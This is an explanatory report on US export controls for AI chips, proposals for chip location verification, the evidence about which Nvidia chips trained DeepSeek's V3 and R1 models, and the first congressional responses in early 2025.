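# DeepSeek's 2025 models and the push in Congress to tighten AI chip controls

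## Chip export controls and location checks before DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that released two language models, V3 and R1, in the winter of 2024–25. Both came close to the best American models of the time. By then, the United States had spent more than two years restricting sales to China of the chips used to train such models. Members of Congress from both parties took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the restrictions were too loose or poorly enforced. Some later backed a technical remedy that predated DeepSeek's models, a way for an exported chip to confirm which country it is in.

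### The limits of October 2022

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled goods and a separate Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive them. It also decides on licence applications and investigates violations. For some goods BIS announces a "presumption of denial", which means that it expects to refuse most applications, so the licence requirement works much like a ban.

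AI chips came under this system in October 2022, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS gave as its reasons that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. From 21 October 2022 a chip needed a licence for China, with a presumption of denial, if it met two conditions at once:

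- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers exactly meets the second limit, since 300 times 16 is 4,800. The first limit concerns the speed of the links between chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so a chip with slow links is less useful for training even if it calculates quickly. The H100, then the leading AI chip of the American designer Nvidia, exceeded both limits.

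### The H800 and the H20

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a designer could avoid it by missing one. Nvidia did this with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the chip-to-chip link to 400 gigabytes a second, a third below the limit. It made the A800 from the older A100 in the same way. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called the gap "a major loophole" in a letter of 3 February 2025, available on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

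BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It began to judge chips by total processing performance and by performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. Slowing a chip's links to other chips no longer exempted it from the controls, and the H800 now needed a licence.

Reuters reported on 21 March 2023 that Nvidia had adapted the H100 for China as the H800, and the new rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 25 October 2023. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully buy H800s without a licence for about seven months, from about March to late October 2023. Warren and Hawley wrote that industry lobbying had delayed the correction "for over a year". That is about the time between the two rules, but the H800 was on the market for only the later part of it. The 2023 rule did not make earlier purchases unlawful, so a Chinese company could keep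 using the H800s it already had.

Nvidia responded in November 2023 with three more chips for China, the best known of which is the H20. It is a modified H100 with fast memory but fewer processing cores, which reduce its computing power. This makes it poorly suited to training but quite well suited to inference, which means running a finished model for users. In 2024, BIS put controls on the type of memory the H20 uses, but the chip itself was still on sale in China when Warren and Hawley wrote their letter. They wanted it restricted, arguing that computing power for running models mattered at least as much as computing power for training them.

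### Chips that leave by another country

Performance limits don't stop smugglers from buying chips in one country and carrying them to another. Export officials use the term "diversion" for moving an exported chip to a country or user that its export terms did not allow. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. Exporters are supposed to catch such buyers by checking names against the Entity List, but anyone can register a new company within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it.

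BIS had tried to deal with the problem by widening the map. The October 2023 update extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips to China. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The Congressional Research Service describes them as follows:

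- The first tier held the United States and 18 partner countries, which needed no licences.
- The second held most of the rest of the world. Approved data centres there could import chips under a general authorisation, with a presumption of approval, and BIS set a ceiling on the total computing power that each company could place in each country.
- The third held China, Russia and North Korea, among others, and kept the presumption of denial.

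The rule was also meant to stop Chinese customers from renting restricted chips through foreign cloud services, and it limited Chinese access to the internal parameters of the most advanced closed American models. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule.

Quotas of this kind depend on the chips staying at the locations listed in the paperwork. BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after the first export, as Burga told Mulligan (2025) in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

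### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

The obvious answer, a satellite positioning receiver, works badly here. Data centres tend to block the signals, and researchers have built equipment that fakes them for about $200. The internet address of a machine is just as easy to disguise. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne compared the options in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper of May 2024 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank. They preferred a method that relies on the time a message takes to travel:

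1. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge: a fresh number that nobody could have guessed beforehand.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and sends the reply back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip has answered.
4. The server takes the time between sending and receiving, halves it to get the one-way time, and multiplies by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

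Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there.

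The same reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres away, well inside the circle. If the owner had registered the chip in Singapore and moved it to Malaysia, this measurement would not reveal the move. Several landmark servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this approach and the difficulty of turning delays into distances. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests with rented chips in which the precision was 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense and 298 kilometres where the nearest usable one was farther away.

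Brass and Aarne applied the calculation to real network measurements between data centres. A message between Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which gives a maximum distance of 933 kilometres. A server in Osaka could therefore confirm that a chip in Tokyo was not in China. From Shanghai to Osaka, the one-way time was 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance 4,848 kilometres, more than three times the real distance. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes much of China but also all of Japan, so a regulator could conclude only that the test had not shown the chip to be outside China.

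The method's most important property is that a fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow reply proves very little about where it is. An owner can delay a message but cannot make it travel faster than light. Internet traffic also takes detours and waits in queues. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A delay that long is consistent with a chip being anywhere on Earth. Any system built on the method therefore needs servers close to the chips and a policy for honest owners with slow connections.

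### Ways to cheat, and things the check cannot see

A smuggler might lease a private fibre line to avoid the delays of the public internet. Brass and Aarne take this possibility seriously and estimate that a line would cost $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Schemes that estimate distance from ordinary internet speeds would then give wrong results. The simple limit in the Singapore example is less vulnerable because it already assumes that the signal travels at full speed through the fibre. To beat that limit, the smuggler would need radio or laser links, which can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A cautious regulator could assume this higher speed from the start. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 kilometres, still short of Shenzhen. But this would cause more false alarms. Brass and Aarne guessed from some experiments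 that nearby chips might then fail to prove their position more than half the time.

The secret key is probably the weaker point. If someone copies it out of a chip in Shenzhen, a computer in Singapore can quickly answer the challenges in the chip's place. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, very small and hard to remove without specialised tools. But Fist and colleagues note that Nvidia had said the security of its H100 generation was not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key, but they have so far tested this only on a small scale.

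Even when accurate, a location check shows only the region a chip is in, not who owns it or what work it is doing. Supporters say this protects customers' privacy, but it also means the check cannot detect remote use. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a sceptical paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The check would show the same lawful location in both cases.

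A chip's failure to respond to a location check is also hard to interpret. The chip may have been smuggled, but some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. In practice, the check would produce leads for investigators. BIS would still need people to follow them up, and both CSIS and Mulligan describe the agency as short of resources.

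### How far the idea had got by January 2025

In its October 2023 rule, BIS gave researchers a reason to work on chip-level controls. It asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested that chips with such features might become exempt from export controls. The request did not address the chips' location.

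On 8 January 2024 *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers written with IAPS, argued for using the security features of AI chips to support export policy. It called for an interagency group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, and commercial incentives for chip companies. Ten days later Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published a study directly addressing the exemption BIS had suggested. Two of its ideas appear in the later CNAS paper. One is a cap on the number of chips that can communicate at high speed, which would keep exported chips out of large training clusters. The other is an "offline licence", a permit that a chip uses up as it works and that the owner must renew. Both ideas restrict a chip's use and would need strong protection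 against tampering.

Location verification was a more modest proposal. IAPS judged a software-only version "both feasible and relatively cheap", estimating that it would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Existing Nvidia and AMD chips had security modules that a firmware update could probably adapt, and Brass and Aarne thought a few dozen landmark servers would be enough for the narrow task of showing that a chip is outside restricted countries. They estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures extremely tentative. CSIS later gave a much higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers. It assumed both more servers and a higher cost for each, about $25,000 a year, which is several times the IAPS figure. Both estimates are far below the cost of designing a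 leading AI chip, which CSIS puts at over $500 million.

By 11 December 2024, weeks before DeepSeek became a topic in Washington, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri had listed country-level location verification among measures that were "implementable immediately". They thought Nvidia's early software for confirming a chip's identity might already contain the core of it. To encourage adoption, they proposed that for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, BIS presume approval for chips that could verify their location and denial for chips that could not.

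"Immediately" was optimistic. The paper took its cost estimate from Brass and Aarne, who had written that the system would not be viable until several questions were answered, including who would run it, how the keys would work and where the servers would go. The two papers are not really independent support for each other, and the circle of authors was small. Aarne and Fist had written the January report together, and Burga had worked at IAPS. The engineering later advanced, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) records a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and Nvidia's confirmation that it was developing a system on the same principle. In January 2025, though, the idea was still a proposal in policy papers, with a plausible design but no rule that required it.

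Congress had shown some interest by then. In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, directed the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms for export control. The directive, which placed no duty on chipmakers, accompanied the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025. That bill went onto the Senate calendar on 25 July 2024, and the bill-tracking site Legilist lists no later action on it. The first bill to require location verification appears to have been the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025.

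## Which chips trained DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, having trained the same base model further to work through a problem at length before answering. The company let anyone download and run both models.

Whether DeepSeek's models showed that US export controls had failed depends partly on which chips trained them. Public debate has often confused the chips that trained V3 and R1 with DeepSeek's other chips and with those it used for later models. DeepSeek has described the chips that trained V3 and R1 in detail, but most of what is known about the others comes from analysts and unnamed officials.

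### Why the models came as a shock

In its own tests, DeepSeek found V3 comparable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). R1 did about as well as o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2%. R1 was somewhat behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and far behind on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

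The low cost surprised people even more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that did about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) on H100s. DeepSeek used 2.788 million on H800s, about an eleventh as many. Investors reasoned that Nvidia might sell far fewer chips if good models needed so few. Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*.

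V3 took fewer GPU-hours to train than Llama mostly because it uses fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion but is a "mixture of experts", made up largely of many small networks. It picks a few of these networks for each token, so it uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. Llama therefore uses about 11 times as many parameters per token, which matches the ratio of GPU-hours. Both companies trained their models on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so V3's saving is about what one would expect from its design.

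The research firm SemiAnalysis thought the excitement had gone too far. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates* that GPT-4o was already seven months old when V3 appeared. They cited estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. Google had also released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, to much less attention. SemiAnalysis still credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of cost and ability.

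### The V3 training run

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the China version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell there without a licence until October 2023. It divided the work as follows:

- Pre-training, in which the model learns from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours.
- Training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000.
- Post-training, which improves its answers and its reasoning, took 5,000.

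These add up to 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days (1,361 hours) on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The company also reported needing 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the pre-training figure.

Figures can agree with one another and still be false, since a company hiding chips could adjust them all together. A better test is whether 2,048 H800s could have done the work in that time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token:

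6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The pre-training hours come to about 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the H800's processor at nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and about twice that for 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the heavy calculation. The run needed about a third of the 16-bit maximum, or a sixth of the 8-bit maximum. Neither share is unusual for a large training run, so DeepSeek's account is physically plausible without hidden chips.

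The software DeepSeek wrote for V3 is further evidence of which chips it used. In a mixture of experts, tokens must travel to whichever chips hold the networks that process them. DeepSeek found that this traffic would take about as long as the calculations. Its engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips send data for one batch of work while they calculate another. They also limited each token to four servers, because the links between servers carried only 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 for the links between the eight chips inside a server.

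That last number is consistent with an H800. Its link speed of 400 gigabytes a second counts traffic in both directions, so at most 200 can go each way, and real systems fall somewhat short of the maximum. An H100 can send more than twice as much. Some of DeepSeek's work would also have helped on H100s, where traffic between servers is a bottleneck too. The design is good evidence that DeepSeek trained large models on H800s, though it doesn't rule out that the company also had better chips.

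### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek said its estimate covered only the final training of V3 and excluded earlier research and test runs. The estimate also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues, so the price of $2 an hour is a notional value for the chips' time and a poor guide to what the company spent. V3's post-training also used an early model in the R1 series, and the estimate excludes the cost of training that model.

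Patel and colleagues wrote that treating this figure as V3's full cost was like treating one part of a product's bill of materials as the whole. Developing one of V3's memory-saving methods had taken DeepSeek several months and required additional staff and chip time. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and estimated the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them.

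These larger sums cover everything DeepSeek had bought, including chips it used for other work, so they are consistent with the $5.576 million figure. But they show that, contrary to popular belief, a newcomer with $6 million could not have built V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money was no obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

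### What DeepSeek later disclosed about R1

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no figures for computing power. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left the figures out deliberately because they would show that the company had more chips than popular accounts suggested.

The figures came out in September 2025 with the version in the journal *Nature*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They put the cost in the supplementary information, and the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes it too. DeepSeek first tried its method on a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia's older A100 chips. It then trained the full-size models on 512 H800s:

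- R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by trial and error, took about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours.
- R1 itself took about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours.
- Creating example answers for R1 to learn from took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

Training R1 took a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The headline of CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* is misleading because it leaves out the cost of V3's base model, which R1 was built on. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on that base model. Using DeepSeek's exact figures, V3 and R1 together come to about 2.94 million GPU-hours and $5.87 million.

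The disclosure is a partial answer to Patel and colleagues. R1's extra training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's training, so it did not require a large hidden cluster. But DeepSeek didn't say how many hours it used on A100s, and its total does not appear to include failed attempts. Journal reviewers can ask a company to disclose more but don't inspect its data centres.

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created DeepSeek, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, according to Patel and colleagues, before the United States restricted them. DeepSeek's use of A100s may therefore not have been improper, although The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* describes it as something DeepSeek "admitted".

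### Where the H800s came from

High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023, while Chinese firms could still buy H800s without a licence. V3's base model has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so its training must have still been running at least nine months after legal sales ended. Training on H800s was lawful if DeepSeek or High-Flyer had bought them before then, but the technical papers give no purchase dates.

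The main evidence on this point comes from Nvidia. *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a Reuters article republished by NDTV, quotes the company's June 2025 statement to Reuters: "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." The Decoder later reported that Nvidia had confirmed delivery before the restrictions took effect. Nvidia knows what it sold and who first bought it, but it had good reason to want the sales to look lawful. Neither article gives order dates or quantities.

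A second source from inside Nvidia was less informative than it looked. On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about records the committee had obtained from Nvidia. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes a statement in the records that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". He argued that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get nearly the best performance of the time out of second-rate chips.

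The quoted words appear exactly in the abstract of DeepSeek's own 2024 paper. They seem to confirm DeepSeek's account from inside Nvidia, but an employee summarising the paper could have copied them without checking anything. The letter also attributes the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", a phrase the paper uses to describe DeepSeek's own work. Moolenaar applied it to Nvidia's help, and the headline of Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) repeats that reading.

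Although Moolenaar was a strong critic of both Nvidia and DeepSeek, he based the letter's argument on H800s and did not allege that DeepSeek had obtained them illegally. He also acknowledged that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist when Nvidia worked with it. In the same letter he described DeepSeek as running on chips "restricted from export to China". That is true of the H800 today, but a Chinese company could lawfully buy one in mid-2023. Much of the argument about DeepSeek's "banned" chips depends on whether the speaker means the rules today or the rules in mid-2023.

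### How many chips DeepSeek had

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. H100 exports to China had required a licence since October 2022, so a stock of that size would have meant large-scale smuggling.

On 31 January Patel and colleagues published an estimate with the same total but a very different meaning. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. They estimated that about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. That leaves some 30,000, presumably H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence at the time. The 10,000 older A100s were in addition to these. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them in several places and used them for both financial trading and AI.

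Patel and colleagues wrote "we believe" and referred readers to a separate product, their Accelerator Model, for details, so outsiders can't readily check how they arrived at their numbers. Their estimate still makes more sense than Wang's. It explains where most of the chips could have come from lawfully, and it suggests that the figure of 50,000 might have come from someone mistaking the total for all Hopper chips for a count of H100s.

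According to NDTV, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s it obtained after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify how many. These accounts fit the SemiAnalysis estimate of 10,000, but they would fit a much lower number, such as 1,000, equally well.

Nvidia made its statement about "lawfully acquired H800 products" in reply to a question about which chips DeepSeek had used, so it does not necessarily contradict these sources. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s and kept H100s for other work. If Patel and colleagues were right about the 10,000 H800s, the V3 run needed about a fifth of them and the R1 runs about a twentieth, so DeepSeek did not need H100s for either. H100s could still have helped with the research and test runs that the company left out of its cost estimate, but no public evidence settles whether they did.

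"Access" could also include renting, so some of the H100s might have been in foreign data centres where DeepSeek paid for time. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully, but bringing H100s into China would have broken US rules.

### Singapore and the shell companies

In early 2025, US officials began to investigate whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Customers with billing addresses there accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales, which gave officials a reason to look. But companies often receive the bill in one country and the goods in another, and shipments to Singapore brought in less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The sales figures alone are therefore weak evidence of smuggling through Singapore, and even weaker evidence that DeepSeek obtained chips that way.

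Singapore police reportedly raided 22 locations and arrested at least nine people, and in February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud. NDTV reported that local media had linked the case to Nvidia chips bound for DeepSeek. That link is not an official finding that DeepSeek received the chips, and nothing in the report connects them to the training of V3 or R1.

The US government made its most direct accusation in June 2025, when a senior State Department official anonymously told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. The official also said that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls and was trying to gain remote access to chips in data centres there.

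The official would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls and gave no details of the shell companies, so "sought to use" may describe a failed attempt. US rules let Chinese companies use restricted chips in data centres remotely unless the company was on a trade blacklist or the exporter knew that the work would help to develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on such a blacklist at the time. The official had therefore described both a possible crime and remote access that was probably legal, which a check on the chips' location would not have flagged.

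DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked how it had acquired its Nvidia chips and whether it had used shell companies. Its silence makes the allegations harder to dismiss but is not evidence for them. The official presumably had access to unreleased intelligence. Until some of it is made public, the claim that DeepSeek had some H100s is fairly credible, since Patel and colleagues and the three Reuters sources agree with it. The claim about shell companies has much less support.

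### The Blackwell allegations

The later reports concern Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to Hopper. The United States has not allowed its export to China. DeepSeek called it "next-generation" in the V3 paper of December 2024. Even if the reports are correct, smuggled Blackwells can't explain how the company trained the models that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people with knowledge of the matter who said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Smugglers had the chips installed in data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), which summarises the same report, adds that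 the smugglers dismantled the servers after companies developing server equipment had inspected the installations.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, that it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about "phantom datacenters". It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it followed up every tip. The method is more plausible than that suggests, because it closely resembles the reported case in Malaysia that Fist and colleagues had described a year earlier. Tom's Hardware also reported that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers to Nvidia's much larger rack systems because they were easier to move unnoticed. Smuggling a few thousand Blackwells this way would mean moving several hundred servers, which is a large but feasible operation.

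A senior Trump administration official made a similar allegation in February 2026. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in its data centre in China's Inner Mongolia region. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* identifies the model as DeepSeek-V4. The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

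Reuters called this the US government's confirmation of the earlier report. The statement carries more weight than one from another anonymous industry source would, because the government can draw on intelligence. But it comes from one unnamed official, who provided no documents and may have relied on some of the same people as The Information. Other outlets, including Virginia Business, repeated the claim without adding a second source.

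The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model before releasing it. The allegation is therefore hard to disprove, because a model with no trace of Blackwell chips would also fit the prediction.

Physical or statistical evidence would be stronger than more anonymous statements, and researchers have started to look for it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported in November that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. To support the charge against DeepSeek, a test would have to find these fingerprints in the company's own models and distinguish Blackwell chips from software that behaves like them. Telling them apart could be difficult because DeepSeek wrote code for V3 that made H800s scale numbers in small groups, much as Blackwell chips can do in hardware.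 Even a reliable fingerprint would not show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells abroad without smuggling any.

The table lists the evidence for each type of chip. "Lawful" means allowed under US export rules when DeepSeek or High-Flyer is thought to have acquired the chips.

| Chip | Reported number and use | Legal status when acquired | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
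| A100 | About 10,000; early experiments for R1 | Lawful, if bought in 2021 as reported | Good for the use, which DeepSeek disclosed; the number comes from Patel and colleagues |
| H800 | 2,048 for V3 and 512 for R1, from a stock of perhaps 10,000 | Lawful without a licence until October 2023 | Strong for the use, with detailed and plausible technical figures; the purchase date depends on Nvidia's word |
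| H20 | Perhaps 30,000; specific use unknown | Lawful without a licence in January 2025 | Weak to moderate; inferred from the total given by Patel and colleagues |
| H100 | Perhaps 10,000; use unknown | Unlawful to export to China without a licence; remote use abroad generally lawful | Moderate that DeepSeek had some; weak for the number; poor for the claim of 50,000 |
| Blackwell | Several thousand; a model after V3 and R1 | Unlawful to export to China; remote use abroad generally lawful | Weak to moderate; several unnamed sources and no published documents |

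## The first demands in Washington, January and February 2025

Congress reacted before most of the evidence about DeepSeek's chips was public. In the last week of January 2025, members had the V3 paper, which named the H800, and had seen Nvidia's shares fall sharply, but they did not yet have the SemiAnalysis estimate or DeepSeek's figures for R1. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for Silicon Valley, according to Channels TV's *DeepSeek* (2025). From 29 January, members of both parties made demands of his administration at a hearing, in two letters and in bills.

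### Lutnick's confirmation hearing

On 29 January the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary, the official who oversees BIS. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said in her opening statement that this responsibility "just got a lot bigger" with the news from China and the $600 billion loss.

*Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, shows Lutnick discussing DeepSeek with five Republicans: Deb Fischer, Todd Young, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and John Curtis. To explain DeepSeek's success, he said it had relied on Meta's open models, bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls, and stolen American intellectual property. "I do not believe that DeepSeek was done all above board," he told Budd. He offered no evidence of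 theft, and his explanations call for different remedies. Meta lets almost anyone download its models, so DeepSeek had no need to steal them. Schmitt raised the possibility of distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, which limits on chip exports do little to prevent.

Lutnick's own remedy was to back export controls with tariffs. Without tariffs, he said, the controls were "like a whack-a-mole model", in which the United States blocks one route and China finds another. He argued that the threat of tariffs would give China a reason to accept being denied the chips. He didn't explain how it would deter private smugglers, who don't pay the tariffs.

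The senators disagreed about what DeepSeek meant. Schmitt hoped for a "Sputnik moment" and wanted less effort to go into controlling AI at home. Curtis doubted the reported low cost and called DeepSeek "TikTok on steroids" because of the influence it might give the Chinese government. Budd asked whether DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, might have bet against American shares, and Lutnick agreed that this was worth looking at. Budd was also the only one of the five to mention that the chips were allegedly "export compliant".

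Axios (2025) reported that the hearing produced few policy specifics. In the exchanges about DeepSeek, nobody named the H20 or proposed a particular change to the chip rules. The written questions afterwards went a little further. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), Jerry Moran of Kansas wrote that DeepSeek "challenges the convention" that chip controls slow China's development of leading models, but he thought the existing measures inadequate and wanted stronger ones. Lutnick promised to work with him. In answer to a question about Iran, Lutnick wrote that he intended "strong enforcement of export controls to be a hallmark of my tenure". When Tim Sheehy of Montana complained that semiconductor controls had sometimes harmed American companies, Lutnick also agreed to review the controls for such harm.

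Lutnick committed to a tougher attitude but to very little else. When Cantwell asked what would happen to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued two weeks earlier, he replied that he was "not in a position to predict the outcome". She also pointed out, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), that BIS had the same budget as a decade before and twice as many licence requests. He called proper resources critical but named no amount.

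### The letter to the National Security Advisor

On the day of the hearing, John Moolenaar, who chaired the House select committee on China (the House China committee), and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Michael Waltz, Trump's National Security Advisor. Their letter had an official process to influence. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump had ordered a review of the export control system, and they asked Waltz to include the following in it:

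- Consider controls on the H20 and chips of similar ability, and crack down on chips designed for inference as well as those for training.
- Examine the damage done by late updates to the controls.
- Tighten controls on shipments through countries with a high risk of diversion. Countries such as Singapore should face strict licensing unless they were willing to act against shipments to China.
- Consider barring federal agencies from acquiring AI systems based on Chinese models, with exceptions for intelligence and research, and restricting such systems in critical infrastructure.

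The case for controlling the H20 began with a doubtful claim. In their letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cited a blog post by the researcher Lennart Heim and wrote that DeepSeek's new model had "made extensive use" of the chip. DeepSeek's later figures show that it trained R1 on H800s. The company may well have used H20s to run the model for its customers, which is what the chip does best, but the letter did not distinguish between training and running the model. They were more accurate about the H800, which they described as the first chip Nvidia designed specifically to fall outside the controls. The H20 was a later chip of the same kind, and Nvidia was still selling it.

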